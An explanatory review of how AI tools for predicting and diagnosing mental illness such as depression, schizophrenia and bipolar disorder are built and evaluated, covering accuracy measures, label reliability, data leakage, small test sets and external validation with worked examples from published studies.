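# Predicting and diagnosing mental illness with AI: accuracy, personal context and generalising to new patients

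## What these tools predict and how their accuracy is stated

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools for predicting and diagnosing mental illness are computer models that estimate whether a person has, or will develop, a condition such as depression. They work from questionnaires, health records, phone data, speech recordings, written text or brain scans. Some are statistical formulas with a dozen terms, and others are neural networks, which pass the inputs through many layers of simple calculations.

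Part of the interest in these tools comes from how much mental illness goes untreated. In *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*, Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) note that only about one in ten women with clinically significant depressive symptoms around pregnancy and birth receives mental healthcare. Clinicians also have no routine blood test or scan for depression and diagnose it mainly by talking to the patient, which takes time that many services lack. In *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a survey of 31 earlier reviews, Abu-Mahfouz, AlFehaid and colleagues (2026) found that research so far has concentrated on depression and anxiety. The reported accuracy figures are often high, but their meaning depends on which task the model performs, what the researchers compared its output with, and which measure they chose to report.

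### Four different tasks

Screening aims to find people who have a condition now but have not been diagnosed. A family doctor or midwife might use a screening tool with everyone who attends a clinic. An alert should lead to a fuller assessment before anyone starts treatment.

Diagnosing among conditions means working out which one a patient has when they already have symptoms and are seeing a clinician. A psychiatrist may need to tell bipolar disorder from major depression, because the two are treated with different drugs, and a tool's output would inform that choice. A model that separates depressed people from healthy volunteers may not help here, because all the patients in the clinic have symptoms.

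Tracking means following one person over time to see whether their symptoms have improved or worsened. The user is the treating clinician or the patient, and an alert might prompt a phone call, an earlier appointment or a review of the dose.

Forecasting tools predict whether someone will have a first episode (onset) or a relapse, or how well they will respond to a treatment. A prevention service could offer support to someone at high risk of a first episode. If a tool predicts a poor response to one treatment, a psychiatrist could try another first. Someone flagged as at risk may feel well at the time, so a false alarm can cause needless worry and perhaps unnecessary treatment.

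The information a model can use also depends on its task. In Costa and colleagues' survey of 5,372 pregnant women in 13 countries, the best single predictor of a woman's depression score was her score on an anxiety questionnaire she filled in at the same sitting. A model that detects current depression can use that score, but one meant to forecast depression from the start of pregnancy cannot, because the later anxiety score does not exist yet. The researchers narrowed more than 83 variables to 15 by keeping only those that a clinic could have or easily obtain early on and that earlier research had linked to depression. This still only approximated a true forecast, since the survey questioned each woman only once.

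Published reviews often put several tasks under one name. Cruz-Gonzalez, He and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, count both detecting a disorder and predicting the risk of one as "diagnosis", and 25 of the 40 studies they list under "monitoring" aimed to predict how well a treatment would work. A single accuracy range for "diagnosis" may therefore combine results for detecting current disorders with results for predicting future ones. This matters because forecasting is usually harder. Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues report that performance declines more the further ahead a tool predicts.

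### From labelled people to a score

Most of these tools are built with supervised learning, which fits a model to data from people whose diagnoses or outcomes the researchers already know. The pregnancy data are an example.

The researchers start with a group of people and a label for each one. Here the label was each woman's total score on the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, a ten-question form scored from 0 to 30. They then choose the input features, meaning the facts the model will use. The 15 candidate features included age, education, past mental health problems and support from friends and family.

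In a simple model, the predicted score is a starting value plus the sum of each feature's value multiplied by its weight. To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that bring the predictions closest to the labels. Costa and colleagues used LASSO, which minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. The penalty pushes the weights of uninformative features to exactly zero, which left nine of the 15 features in the model. A history of mental health problems added 2.89 points to a woman's predicted score, with everything else equal, while being ten years older lowered it by 0.3. More flexible methods, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees, can capture combinations of features that a simple sum misses, but a short list of weights can't describe how they work.

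The fitted model can now score someone whose label it has never used. Often the score is a probability. To turn it into a yes or a no, someone has to choose a threshold, and the tool flags anyone who scores at or above it. In a second model, Costa and colleagues counted a woman as depressed if she scored 13 or more on the Edinburgh scale. This model gave a 41-year-old woman with no history of mental health problems a 22.7% probability of depression and classed her as not depressed, but her own answers on the scale placed her in the depressed group. A threshold of 20% would have flagged her, along with every other woman whose probability fell between 20% and the original threshold.

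A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions about an interview or diary. A researcher can paste in an interview transcript, describe the symptoms of depression and ask whether the speaker has them. The LLM relies on its general training and the wording of the request, without being fitted to labelled patients for this purpose. Researchers therefore don't need a labelled group to build the tool, but they still need labelled patients to find out whether its answers are right. The LLM may also reply with a word or a rating instead of a probability. If it does give a probability, nothing in the procedure makes that number match how often such patients turn out to be ill.

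### Where the labels come from

The reference standard, or label, is what researchers compare a model's output with. For depression, it is usually a questionnaire score or the result of a diagnostic interview.

The best-known questionnaire is the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire, or PHQ-9. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) sets out one question for each of the nine symptoms that define major depression in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Patients rate how often each symptom has been a problem over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so totals run from 0 to 27. Mild depression starts at a score of 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The usual cut-off for possible major depression is 10. Kroenke and colleagues expected the clinician to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement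 and a past manic episode before diagnosing a patient with a high score.

Two shorter forms of the PHQ-9 are common in research. The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth question, which asks about thoughts of death and self-harm. This changes very little. *Equivalency of the diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9* (Wu, Levis and colleagues, 2020) found a correlation of 0.996 between the two totals, and the cut-off of 10 suits both. The PHQ-2 keeps only the first two questions, on low mood and loss of interest, and runs from 0 to 6, with a cut-off of 2 or 3. Clinics can use it to decide who should fill in the PHQ-9. *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 alone and in combination with the PHQ-9* (Levis, Sun and He, 2020) estimated that this would spare 57% of people the full nine questions.

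The Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5, or SCID, takes far more work. Columbia Psychiatry, which trains people to use it, describes it as a semi-structured guide for a clinician or trained mental health professional. The clinician version takes 30 minutes to two hours, and the wording suits adults best. In a semi-structured interview, the interviewer asks set questions but may add others, and uses clinical judgement to decide whether a symptom is present. In a fully structured interview, the interviewer reads a script word for word and adds nothing (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2018, *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool*).

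The PHQ is a questionnaire that researchers test against an interview such as the SCID, but those who build AI models often use the PHQ score itself as the label. Such a model estimates how a person would fill in the questionnaire, and the result can differ from an interviewer's conclusion about the same person.

### Counting right and wrong among 1,000 people

Suppose 1,000 adults visit a clinic and interviews show that 100 of them are depressed. An invented screening tool flags 170 people, with these results:

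| | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags. Here it flags 80 of the 100 depressed people and misses the other 20, so sensitivity is 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the tool does not flag. Here that is 810 of 900 people, or 90%.

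Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition (or, in forecasting, will have it), which is the number that matters to someone who has just received an alert. Of the 170 people flagged, 80 (47%) are depressed, so an alert from a tool with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is wrong slightly more often than it is right. The tool wrongly flags only a tenth of the people without depression, but there are 900 of them, so it produces 90 false alerts. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, positive predictive value falls as the condition becomes rarer.

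Plain accuracy is the share of all people whom the tool classifies correctly. That is 80 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 89%. A tool that flagged nobody would have a higher accuracy, 90%, because it would be right about the 900 people without depression, even though it would miss all 100 who have it.

Balanced accuracy removes that absurdity by averaging sensitivity and specificity. The working tool scores 85%. The tool that flags nobody has 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. A tool that flags everyone also scores 50%. But balanced accuracy implicitly weights the two kinds of error. In this clinic, one missed patient lowers sensitivity by one percentage point, because there are 100 depressed people, while one false alarm lowers specificity by a ninth of a point. One missed case therefore counts as much as nine false alarms, and a doctor might well want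 a different weighting.

### Ranking people, and getting the risk right

All of those figures are calculated at a single threshold. To judge the scores before a threshold has been chosen, researchers often use the AUC, short for "area under the curve". The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. With 100 depressed people and 900 others, there are 90,000 such pairs. If the depressed person scores higher in 81,000 of them (a tie counts as half), the AUC is 0.90. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

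*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.90 for the PHQ-9 against semi-structured interviews in pooled data. The PHQ-9 therefore ranks people well, but scores for people with and without major depression still overlap, so any threshold misclassifies some people. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* reports that, in the same collection of studies, people with major depression averaged 13 points and people without it averaged 4, with a wide spread around both averages.

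This is why two tools with the same AUC can flag very different numbers of people. Two clinics might give the PHQ-9 to the same 1,000 adults, 100 of whom are depressed, with one clinic flagging scores of 8 or more and the other scores of 15 or more. Negeri and colleagues put sensitivity at 92% and specificity at 74% for the lower threshold, so the first clinic would flag 326 people, 92 of them depressed. At 15, sensitivity drops to 52% and specificity rises to 96%, so the second clinic would flag 88 people, 52 of them depressed. The AUC is the same in both clinics because they rank the 1,000 people identically, but the first has nearly four times as many assessments to arrange and the second misses 48 of the 100 depressed patients.

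Two models with the same AUC can flag different numbers of people even at the same threshold. If a second model gives everyone exactly half the risk that the first does, both rank people in the same order, so they have the same AUC. But if both flag anyone with a risk of 20% or more, the second flags only people whom the first puts at 40% or above.

Those two models differ in calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20 in every 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. Researchers check this by grouping people with similar predictions and counting how many in each group turn out to be ill. If the first model is well calibrated, the second understates everyone's risk by half, and a doctor who relies on it will leave people without help they need. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support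 medical decisions* (2024) links miscalibration to systematic overtreatment and undertreatment, and notes that studies report calibration less often than measures of ranking.

A well-calibrated model can still fail to distinguish people who are depressed from those who are not. If a model assigned a 10% risk to each of the 1,000 adults, 100 of whom are depressed, its predictions would match the observed frequency perfectly, but its AUC would be 0.5.

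## How the tests are built and why they often overstate accuracy

To test a model, researchers compare its output with the labels for people whose data they kept out of training. Inconsistent labels usually make a good model look worse than it is, but mistakes in setting up the test usually make a model look better, because they give it advantages it won't have in a clinic. Published accuracies tend to be too high.

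### How often clinicians agree on a diagnosis

Every label for depression depends on somebody's judgement, either the patient's on a questionnaire or a clinician's, and clinicians' judgements vary. In a study the British psychiatrist Kendell reported in 1971, large audiences of trained psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles watched the same filmed interviews with eight patients. The two groups disagreed sharply about some of the patients. The Americans used "schizophrenia" much more broadly, for patients whom the British would have diagnosed with depression, mania, a neurotic illness or a personality disorder. A model trained on American diagnoses of the time would have learned the American usage, and British doctors would have found it inaccurate even with identical patients.

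Later diagnostic manuals, starting with the DSM-III in 1980, set out explicit lists of criteria so that doctors would agree more often. Researchers usually measure such agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two psychiatrists assess the same patients and each diagnoses depression in half of them. They would agree on 50% of the patients by chance. If they agree on 64%, kappa is (0.64 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.28. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

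The DSM-5 field trials, published in 2013, also found a kappa of 0.28 for major depression. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) compares these trials with earlier ones. The DSM-III trials had reported an overall kappa of 0.72. The DSM-5 trials found 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. The standard for agreement had also fallen. In the 1970s researchers called only values above 0.7 satisfactory, whereas the DSM-5 team described anything from 0.40 to 0.59 as "good".

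The figure for depression may be low partly because of how the trials were designed. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* describes the 0.28 as test-retest reliability, which compares the results of separate interviews with the same patient. Some disagreements may therefore have arisen because the patient gave a different account the second time.

Boberg and colleagues ruled this out by giving doctors the same written cases. They asked 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries to diagnose up to two of nine cases each, choosing from a list of 30 disorders. Two doctors given the same case agreed about 55% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance, which gives a score of 0.48 on a scale interpreted like kappa. Senior psychiatrists had agreed on a diagnosis for each case beforehand, and 66% of the doctors' answers matched it. The share was 94%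 for the bipolar case and 88% for the depression case, but between 37% and 54% for the three schizophrenia cases. Doctors with 15 years' experience agreed with each other no more than beginners did. The doctors couldn't ask follow-up questions, so the figures may not apply exactly to real consultations.

A more structured interview can help raters agree on a diagnosis. *Navigating young minds*, a study of the Greek version of a diagnostic interview for children and adolescents, reports a kappa of 0.84 between raters for major depression, based on only 18 interviews.

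Even when clinicians agree on a diagnosis, the patients who receive it may have little in common. The DSM requires five of nine symptoms for major depression, including low mood or loss of interest. This allows 227 combinations, and two people with the diagnosis can have only one symptom in common. The sleep symptom covers both people who can hardly sleep and people who sleep most of the day, so a model used to detect depression from sleep data has to give both the same label.

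### What an unreliable label does to the score

Suppose again that a clinic has 1,000 adults, 100 of whom are truly depressed. The interviewers recognise 80 of those 100 and wrongly diagnose 45 of the other 900, so the reference standard lists 125 people as depressed. A model that flagged exactly the 100 who are truly depressed would match only 80 of those 125 diagnoses. Its measured sensitivity would be 64%, even though it had made no mistakes.

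The calculation assumes that the model cannot predict the interviewers' errors. If the errors follow a pattern, a model can learn it and score higher than one that is always right. Boberg and colleagues found such patterns. Doctors who missed schizophrenia often diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder, a personality disorder or bipolar disorder instead. More labels from the same doctors would not correct this, and a model trained on those labels would repeat the mistake while its measured accuracy stayed high.

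If a model matches a diagnosis 95% of the time, and clinicians agree with each other far less often, it makes sense to look at how the researchers ran the test.

### Cross-validation

A flexible model can fit its training data almost perfectly by picking up chance patterns in that particular group of people. This is called overfitting, and it makes a model's accuracy on its training data a poor guide to its accuracy on new people. Small studies usually address this with k-fold cross-validation. Researchers divide the participants into k equal groups, or folds, often ten. They train the model on all but one fold, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until each fold has been the test set once. The reported accuracy is the average across these rounds. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single person.

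Cross-validation is a form of internal validation, which means testing a model on data held back from the study used to train it. Done properly, it gives a fair estimate of how well the model would perform on more people from the same source. But all the data come from the same clinics, recruitment method and period, so cross-validation can't show how well the model would perform if those changed. To find out, researchers need external validation, which means testing the unchanged model on people from another study, clinic, country or period.

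Costa and colleagues split their pregnancy data in several ways. When they split the women at random, the model's typical error was 5.31 to 5.40 points on the 30-point Edinburgh scale, depending on the modelling technique. Training on women surveyed before November 2020 and testing on later ones raised the error to between 5.42 and 5.45. Training on Western and Central Europe and testing on South America, Israel and Turkey raised it to between 5.49 and 5.60. These increases are small, but all the women had answered the same online survey during the same pandemic. Accuracy falls further when more changes at once. Abu-Mahfouz and colleagues cite a neural network that detected illness from recordings of the brain's electrical activity with an AUC of 0.99 in its own data and 0.73 in data from elsewhere.

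### When test data leak into training

Cross-validation also fails if information about the test set reaches the model during training, which is called data leakage. Studies with phones and wearables are prone to one form of it because they collect many recordings from each person. If researchers split the recordings at random, most people will have recordings in both the training set and the test set.

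*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) explains the effect with an invented study that tries to detect Parkinson's disease from walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed doesn't separate the groups, so a model tested on a new person would be right about half the time. But if each person is recorded ten times and the recordings are split at random into training and test sets, the training set will include several recordings at exactly 0.4 metres per second, all labelled healthy, and the model will label the next one correctly. It scores 100% by recognising each person, without learning anything about the disease.

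Saeb and colleagues then measured the effect in real phone data from people who were sitting, walking or climbing stairs. With recordings from two people, the model misidentified the activity 27% of the time when tested on a new person, but only 2% of the time when each person's recordings were split between training and testing. With 30 people, the error on new people fell to between 7% and 9%, while the error with split recordings stayed near 2%. Of 62 published studies that predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearables, 28 had split people's recordings in this way. Their median error was 5.6%, against 13.0% in studies that tested on new people. Some of that gap may reflect differences in what the studies predicted, but it is in the direction that splitting recordings would produce.

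If a tool is meant to follow one patient over time, researchers can fairly train it on that patient's earlier records and test it on the later ones, because the tool will have the earlier data when it makes a prediction in practice.

The problem has continued despite the warning. *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* (Caragață, Hnatiuc and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 studies of wearables and body signals, found that about 35% of the papers that followed people over time did not make clear whether the researchers had processed training and test data separately. Studies that claimed more than 95% accuracy from heart-rate patterns often had no strict test on new people or later periods.

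Leakage can also happen before a model is trained. A brain scan yields tens of thousands of measurements, and researchers often keep only those that differ between groups, for example between patients who recovered and patients who did not. Among 10,000 measurements of noise, about 500 will differ at the usual 5% significance level. If researchers select those 500 using every patient's outcome and then run cross-validation, the test patients' outcomes have already influenced the selection, so the noise seems to predict recovery. The correct procedure is to repeat the selection in each round of cross-validation, using only the training folds.

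This fault affects a large share of the studies that try to predict whether depression treatment will work. In *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025) rechecked the studies that Long and colleagues had pooled in a 2024 meta-analysis and found signs of such leakage in at least 20 of those using brain scans (45%) and five of those using clinical information (38%). Without the suspect studies, the pooled result for scans fell from the equivalent of about 78% sensitivity and specificity to about 73%, and the result for clinical information fell from about 69% to 66%. Scans still predicted slightly better, but many of the remaining scan studies used leave-one-out cross-validation, which gives unstable results in small groups.

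### Small test sets

Luck strongly affects the score when a test includes few people. A model that is right about 61% of people in the long run will typically score around 10 percentage points above or below that on a group of 20, and sometimes the gap will be far larger.

*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021) showed how widely measured accuracy can vary in small samples, using brain scans from 934 people with major depression and 934 healthy volunteers. A model built and tested on the full set reached 61% accuracy. The researchers then imitated small studies by drawing 1,000 random samples of every size from 4 to 150 people and running leave-one-out cross-validation on each. Accuracy ranged from 10% to 95% in samples of 20 people, and from 35% to 81% in samples of 100.

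The high scores came from testing on few people rather than training on few. When Flint and colleagues trained models on only 20 people but tested them on 300, no model scored above 69%. When they tested one model trained on 1,254 people on groups of 20, its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%, with a 30% chance of reaching at least 70%. A small test group is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but a team is unlikely to publish a model that does worse than chance.

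Published results broadly fit this prediction. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 176 studies with a pooled accuracy of 82.5% for identifying major depression from biological and neuropsychological markers. But in a 2018 competition, 49 teams with around 170 members tried to detect depression in the collection of scans that Flint and colleagues later used, and they scored between 60% and 65% on a large independent test set. The comparison is loose, since the 176 studies used many markers besides brain structure. However, small scan studies had also reported accuracies of 80% or more, and no team came near that.

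### Learning from the interviewer's questions

A model can pass a clean test on new people and still rely on something that has little to do with how depressed people speak or behave. The best-documented case involves DAIC-WOZ, a set of 189 recorded interviews that many teams have used to build depression detectors. An animated character called Ellie conducts the interviews, and a hidden person chooses her lines from 191 set phrases. The label for each interview is the participant's score on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire.

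Several teams had reported better results when their models were given Ellie's lines as well as the participant's. To find out why, Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, compared models trained on Ellie's lines alone with models trained on the participants' answers. The measure was F1, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity into a score from 0 to 1, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups. A model based on keywords reached 0.85 from the answers and 0.88 from Ellie's lines. A second model, which uses word order, reached 0.72 from the answers and 0.84 from Ellie's lines. The evaluation set had only 35 interviews, 12 of them with depressed people, so a gap of 0.03 could come down to one person. Even so, a model given none of the participant's words should have had great difficulty telling the groups apart.

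The model had learned to use Ellie's follow-up questions as a sign of depression. Ellie asks whether the participant has ever been diagnosed with depression and, if the answer is yes, asks further questions, such as whether the person still goes to therapy and why they stopped. Most of these questions come in the second half of the interview. When the researchers gave the word-order model only Ellie's lines from that half, it scored as well as it did with the whole interview. With only her lines from the first half, it scored 0.60.

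The follow-up questions do help predict depression, since people with a history of treatment are more likely to be depressed now. But Ellie's operator had already learned of that history by asking about it. The model would be of little use where the interviewer asks everyone the same questions, and it would tend to miss people who have never sought help, whom a screening tool most needs to find. Deleting the interviewer's lines removes only part of the problem, because an answer about having quit therapy still reveals what the question was.

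Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, looked for the same shortcut in other collections. In recordings of 116 Italian speakers, whose interviewers were told to say as little as possible, the word-order model scored 0.98 using the interviewers' words and 0.79 using the participants'. In an extended version of DAIC-WOZ with a fully automatic Ellie, the two sources gave similar results on the development data. On the original collection's separate test interviews, the same type of model did worse with Ellie's lines (0.53) than with the participants' (0.68). The shortcut may therefore fail even on new interviews from the same project.

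Models trained on brain scans can take a similar shortcut, because each scanner leaves its own traces in the image. If one hospital scanned mostly patients and another mostly healthy volunteers, a model can do well by recognising the hospital. *Multi-site benchmark classification of major depressive disorder using machine learning* covers 5,365 people from many sites. Its models detected depression with a balanced accuracy of about 62%, which fell to about 52%, barely above guessing, once the researchers removed differences between sites from the data. This adjustment may also have removed some genuine signs of illness, but a result that depends on leaving site differences in the data is a weak basis for a diagnostic tool.

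### Trying many models and reporting the best

Researchers usually build several models, using different algorithms, settings and sets of features, and report the one that scored highest. Suppose a team tests 20 models on the same 100 people, and each model has a true accuracy of 61%. Chance will typically shift each score by about five percentage points, and if the models' errors were independent, the best score would average around 70%. In practice, models tested on the same people make many of the same errors, so the increase is smaller, but reporting the best score still overstates accuracy.

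Watawana and colleagues' results show how far a model's score can fall on interviews that weren't used to select it. They tried several configurations of each type of model on the 35 DAIC-WOZ development interviews and kept the best. The keyword model trained on Ellie's lines scored 0.88 on those interviews but 0.62 on the 47 test interviews. The version trained on participants' answers fell from 0.85 to 0.59. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because both sets are small enough for chance to affect the scores considerably. The earlier DAIC-WOZ results, including those of Burdisso and colleagues, come from the development interviews because the labels for the test interviews were not public.

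Reviewers can add another round of selection. *The diagnostic performance of machine learning*, a meta-analysis of depression detection from resting brain activity, took the best result whenever a study had tried several models on the same data. It also acknowledges that negative results were missing from the articles.

The remedy is to compare models on one part of the data and keep another part untouched until after choosing a model. Saeb and colleagues recommend splitting the training set again to do this. The test set still has to be large, for the reasons Flint and colleagues give.

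### How few models get an independent test

External validation would expose most of these faults, but few teams do it. Of the 44 studies in Caragață and colleagues' review that proposed a machine-learning classifier, three tested it on independent data from another site or period, while 91% relied entirely on cross-validation within a single group of participants. None used a model trained on past patients to make predictions about newly enrolled ones. The median study had 67 participants. Elsewhere, the same review puts the share of studies with independent validation at 23%, without explaining the difference.

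Other reviews also found little external validation. Costa and colleagues examined 22 papers from 2022 and 2023 that predicted mental health problems, most of them with regression. Four used external data, and five reported no test on people outside the training data. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (2026) covers 23 studies that built predictive models, and none had external validation.

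Costa and colleagues recommend that different researchers test a model in other regions or hospitals. If that isn't possible, they advise training on patients recruited up to a certain date and testing on those recruited later, which usually gives a more realistic result than a random split. They also want researchers to check calibration as well as ranking, and to recruit people who resemble the eventual patients. Their own sample didn't meet this last standard, because well-educated women were more likely to answer the survey.

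Two sets of guidelines for studies of prediction models now have versions for AI. TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what researchers should report about a model, such as who took part, how they handled missing data and how they tested the model. Following it gives readers a chance to spot leakage, though it does not make the model accurate. PROBAST+AI is for judging finished studies. Reviewers using the original PROBAST rate the risk of bias in the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis as low, high or unclear. *A review of the application of digital phenotyping* used PROBAST on studies of depression around childbirth, and describes its rule that a model without external validation counts as high risk unless it comes from a large dataset with internal validation. Van de Mortel and van Wingen want anyone doing a meta-analysis to apply PROBAST+AI before pooling results.

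The choice of checklist can affect a review's conclusions. Cruz-Gonzalez and colleagues assessed the 85 studies in their review with general checklists for trials, cohorts and other medical study designs, and concluded that AI tools "appeared to be accurate". The bipolar disorder review used PROBAST, a checklist designed for studies of prediction models. All 23 of its studies did well on participants, predictors and outcomes but showed some risk of bias in the analysis.

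## What health records, phones, voices and brain scans can show

Some kinds of data make it easier to avoid the faults that inflate accuracy. A hospital system may hold records on 100,000 patients, whereas 67% of the sensor studies that Caragață and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 100 participants. These kinds of data also differ in how closely they relate to illness and how much they require of the patient.

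### Health records

Health records contain whatever staff entered during ordinary care, including diagnoses, medication, admissions and free-text notes. They are a good place to look for early signs of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, because doctors often take years to diagnose either one and many patients are first treated for something else.

Lasse Hansen and colleagues (2025) used the records of 24,449 patients aged 15 to 60 in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region to predict first diagnoses of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The patients were in treatment for other disorders, such as anxiety and depression, which Aarhus University's *AI may aid in the timely diagnosis of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder* describes as typically less severe. On the day before each outpatient appointment, their model estimated the chance that the patient would be diagnosed with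 either disorder for the first time within five years.

To turn a record into features, the researchers counted or averaged events such as admissions over the previous six months, year and two years. For the notes, they gave each of 1,000 terms a score that rose with how often it appeared in a patient's notes and fell with how common it was across all patients' notes, so a distinctive word such as "voices" counts for more than one that appears in nearly every note. An algorithm called XGBoost then built a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

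The researchers tested the model on two hospital sites not used in training. HealthDay's *Machine Learning May Predict Progression to Serious Mental Illness* (2025) gives the AUC for either disorder as 0.70 on the training data and 0.64 at the test sites. The other figures below apply when the model flags the highest-risk 4% of predictions.

| Diagnosis within five years | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
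|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either disorder | 0.64 | 9.3% | 96.3% | 13.0% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.80 | 19.4% | 96.3% | 10.8% |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.62 | 9.9% | 96.2% | 8.4% |

The schizophrenia model ranks patients far better than the combined model, but a smaller share of its alerts are right because schizophrenia is rarer. The figures imply that a schizophrenia diagnosis followed about 2% of appointments, compared with between 5% and 6% for either disorder. In 1,000 appointments, the schizophrenia model would raise 40 alerts, about four of them correct, and would miss about 18 appointments that were followed by a diagnosis.

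Hansen and colleagues suggest that bipolar disorder is harder to predict than schizophrenia because it varies more between patients. Some have manic episodes, while others have mostly depressive ones and look much like anyone else with depression. The psychotic symptoms of schizophrenia, such as hearing voices, are more distinctive.

Most of the predictive information came from the clinicians' notes, and a model that used only the notes did about as well as one that used all the data. But a psychiatrist who already suspects schizophrenia will ask about hearing voices and write down the answer, so the model may partly be detecting the psychiatrist's suspicion. Consistent with this, a version without the notes ranked patients less well but tended to give its first correct alert earlier.

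Maite Arribas and colleagues (2026) gave a model a similar task, using the records of 127,868 patients at a mental health trust in south London. None had a psychotic or bipolar disorder at the start, and the model estimated their risk of developing one within six years. The researchers began with 77 possible predictors, including 66 on symptoms and substance use that software had extracted from the notes. According to The Mental Elf's *Spotting bipolar and psychosis risk earlier using routine clinical records*, a blog post about the study, the final model kept 28 predictors, and 3,150 patients went on to receive one of the diagnoses. That is 2.5% of the total, but HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Based Prediction Tool Flags Psychotic and Bipolar Disorder Risk* puts the six-year risk at 8.3%. The second figure is higher because it allows for patients whose records ended early, and the average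 patient had less than two years of follow-up.

The researchers trained the model on four of the trust's five boroughs and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each borough. The average C-index was 0.80. The C-index adapts the AUC to studies that follow people for different lengths of time. It is the chance that, of two patients, the one who received a diagnosis sooner had the higher predicted risk. A C-index of 0.80 therefore means that the model ranks about 80% of pairs correctly, not that it is correct about 80% of the time, as The Mental Elf describes it. The predicted risks also matched the observed ones well.

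The London result looks much better than the Danish 0.64, but the tasks differed. Arribas and colleagues counted all psychotic disorders and made one prediction per patient, at the first diagnosis. Hansen and colleagues made a prediction before every appointment except those in a patient's first three months of care, to avoid flagging people whom staff were already assessing for one of the two disorders. The London model also has not been tested on patients from outside the trust, and HMP Global Learning Network reports that the researchers still consider this necessary. The model may be fairly easy to try elsewhere, since it remained effective without the predictors taken from notes.

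Bipolar disorder may be easier to predict among patients who all start with the same diagnosis. *Predictors of conversion from major depressive disorder to bipolar disorder* covers 52,001 adults in Catalonia whom specialists had newly diagnosed with depression. Over a median follow-up of four years, 7.6% were diagnosed with bipolar disorder. The model predicting this change had a C-index of 0.745. Patients whose depression included psychotic features received the new diagnosis at about three times the rate of the others.

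### Questionnaires compared with brain scans

Health records vary with what each clinician chose to write down. In a research study, everyone can answer the same questions and have the same scan, so researchers can compare the two directly. *Functional Outcome Prediction in Young Adults With Mental Health Symptoms* (Mikolas and colleagues, 2026) did this with 357 people aged 18 to 35 from nine sites in Germany. Most of those with a diagnosis had depression, anxiety or attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder.

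The researchers wanted to predict how well each person would be functioning one and two years later. Clinicians rated this on the Global Assessment of Functioning, a scale of up to 100 that covers symptoms, work and relationships. The researchers counted the 129 people rated 60 or below at either follow-up as impaired.

The clinical data consisted of 126 items from interviews and questionnaires, on subjects such as mood, childhood trauma, friendships and keeping a job. Software divided each brain scan into regions and took 124 measurements per person, covering the thickness or surface area of the outer layer and the volume of deeper structures. Earlier research had found that some regions are slightly smaller on average in people with depression, though larger studies found smaller differences.

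Among the 124 participants with scans, the clinical items predicted impairment with a balanced accuracy of 73% at sites left out of training. The full set of scan measurements reached about 52%, and the best subset, from the hippocampus and amygdala, reached 57.1%. Adding the scans to the clinical items lowered the balanced accuracy to 65.6%.

For this definition of impairment, the highest figure was 76.6%, from a decision tree with five items: current functioning, best functioning in the past year, social functioning, early adversity and a screening score for psychosis. This figure is probably too high, because the researchers chose the tree's candidate items using the same people they then used to cross-validate it.

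Predictions based on current functioning alone scored between 70% and 73%, depending on the method. Much of the prediction therefore comes from expecting people who are struggling now to still be struggling in a year or two, which their clinicians could have guessed.

The extra items did improve the predicted probabilities. Mikolas and colleagues measured these with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. A model with many items scored 0.214 and one with current functioning alone scored 0.311. But giving everybody the average risk of 36% would score about 0.23, so even the better model improved little on that. When the researchers weighed correct alerts against false ones, none of the models they checked did better than treating nobody.

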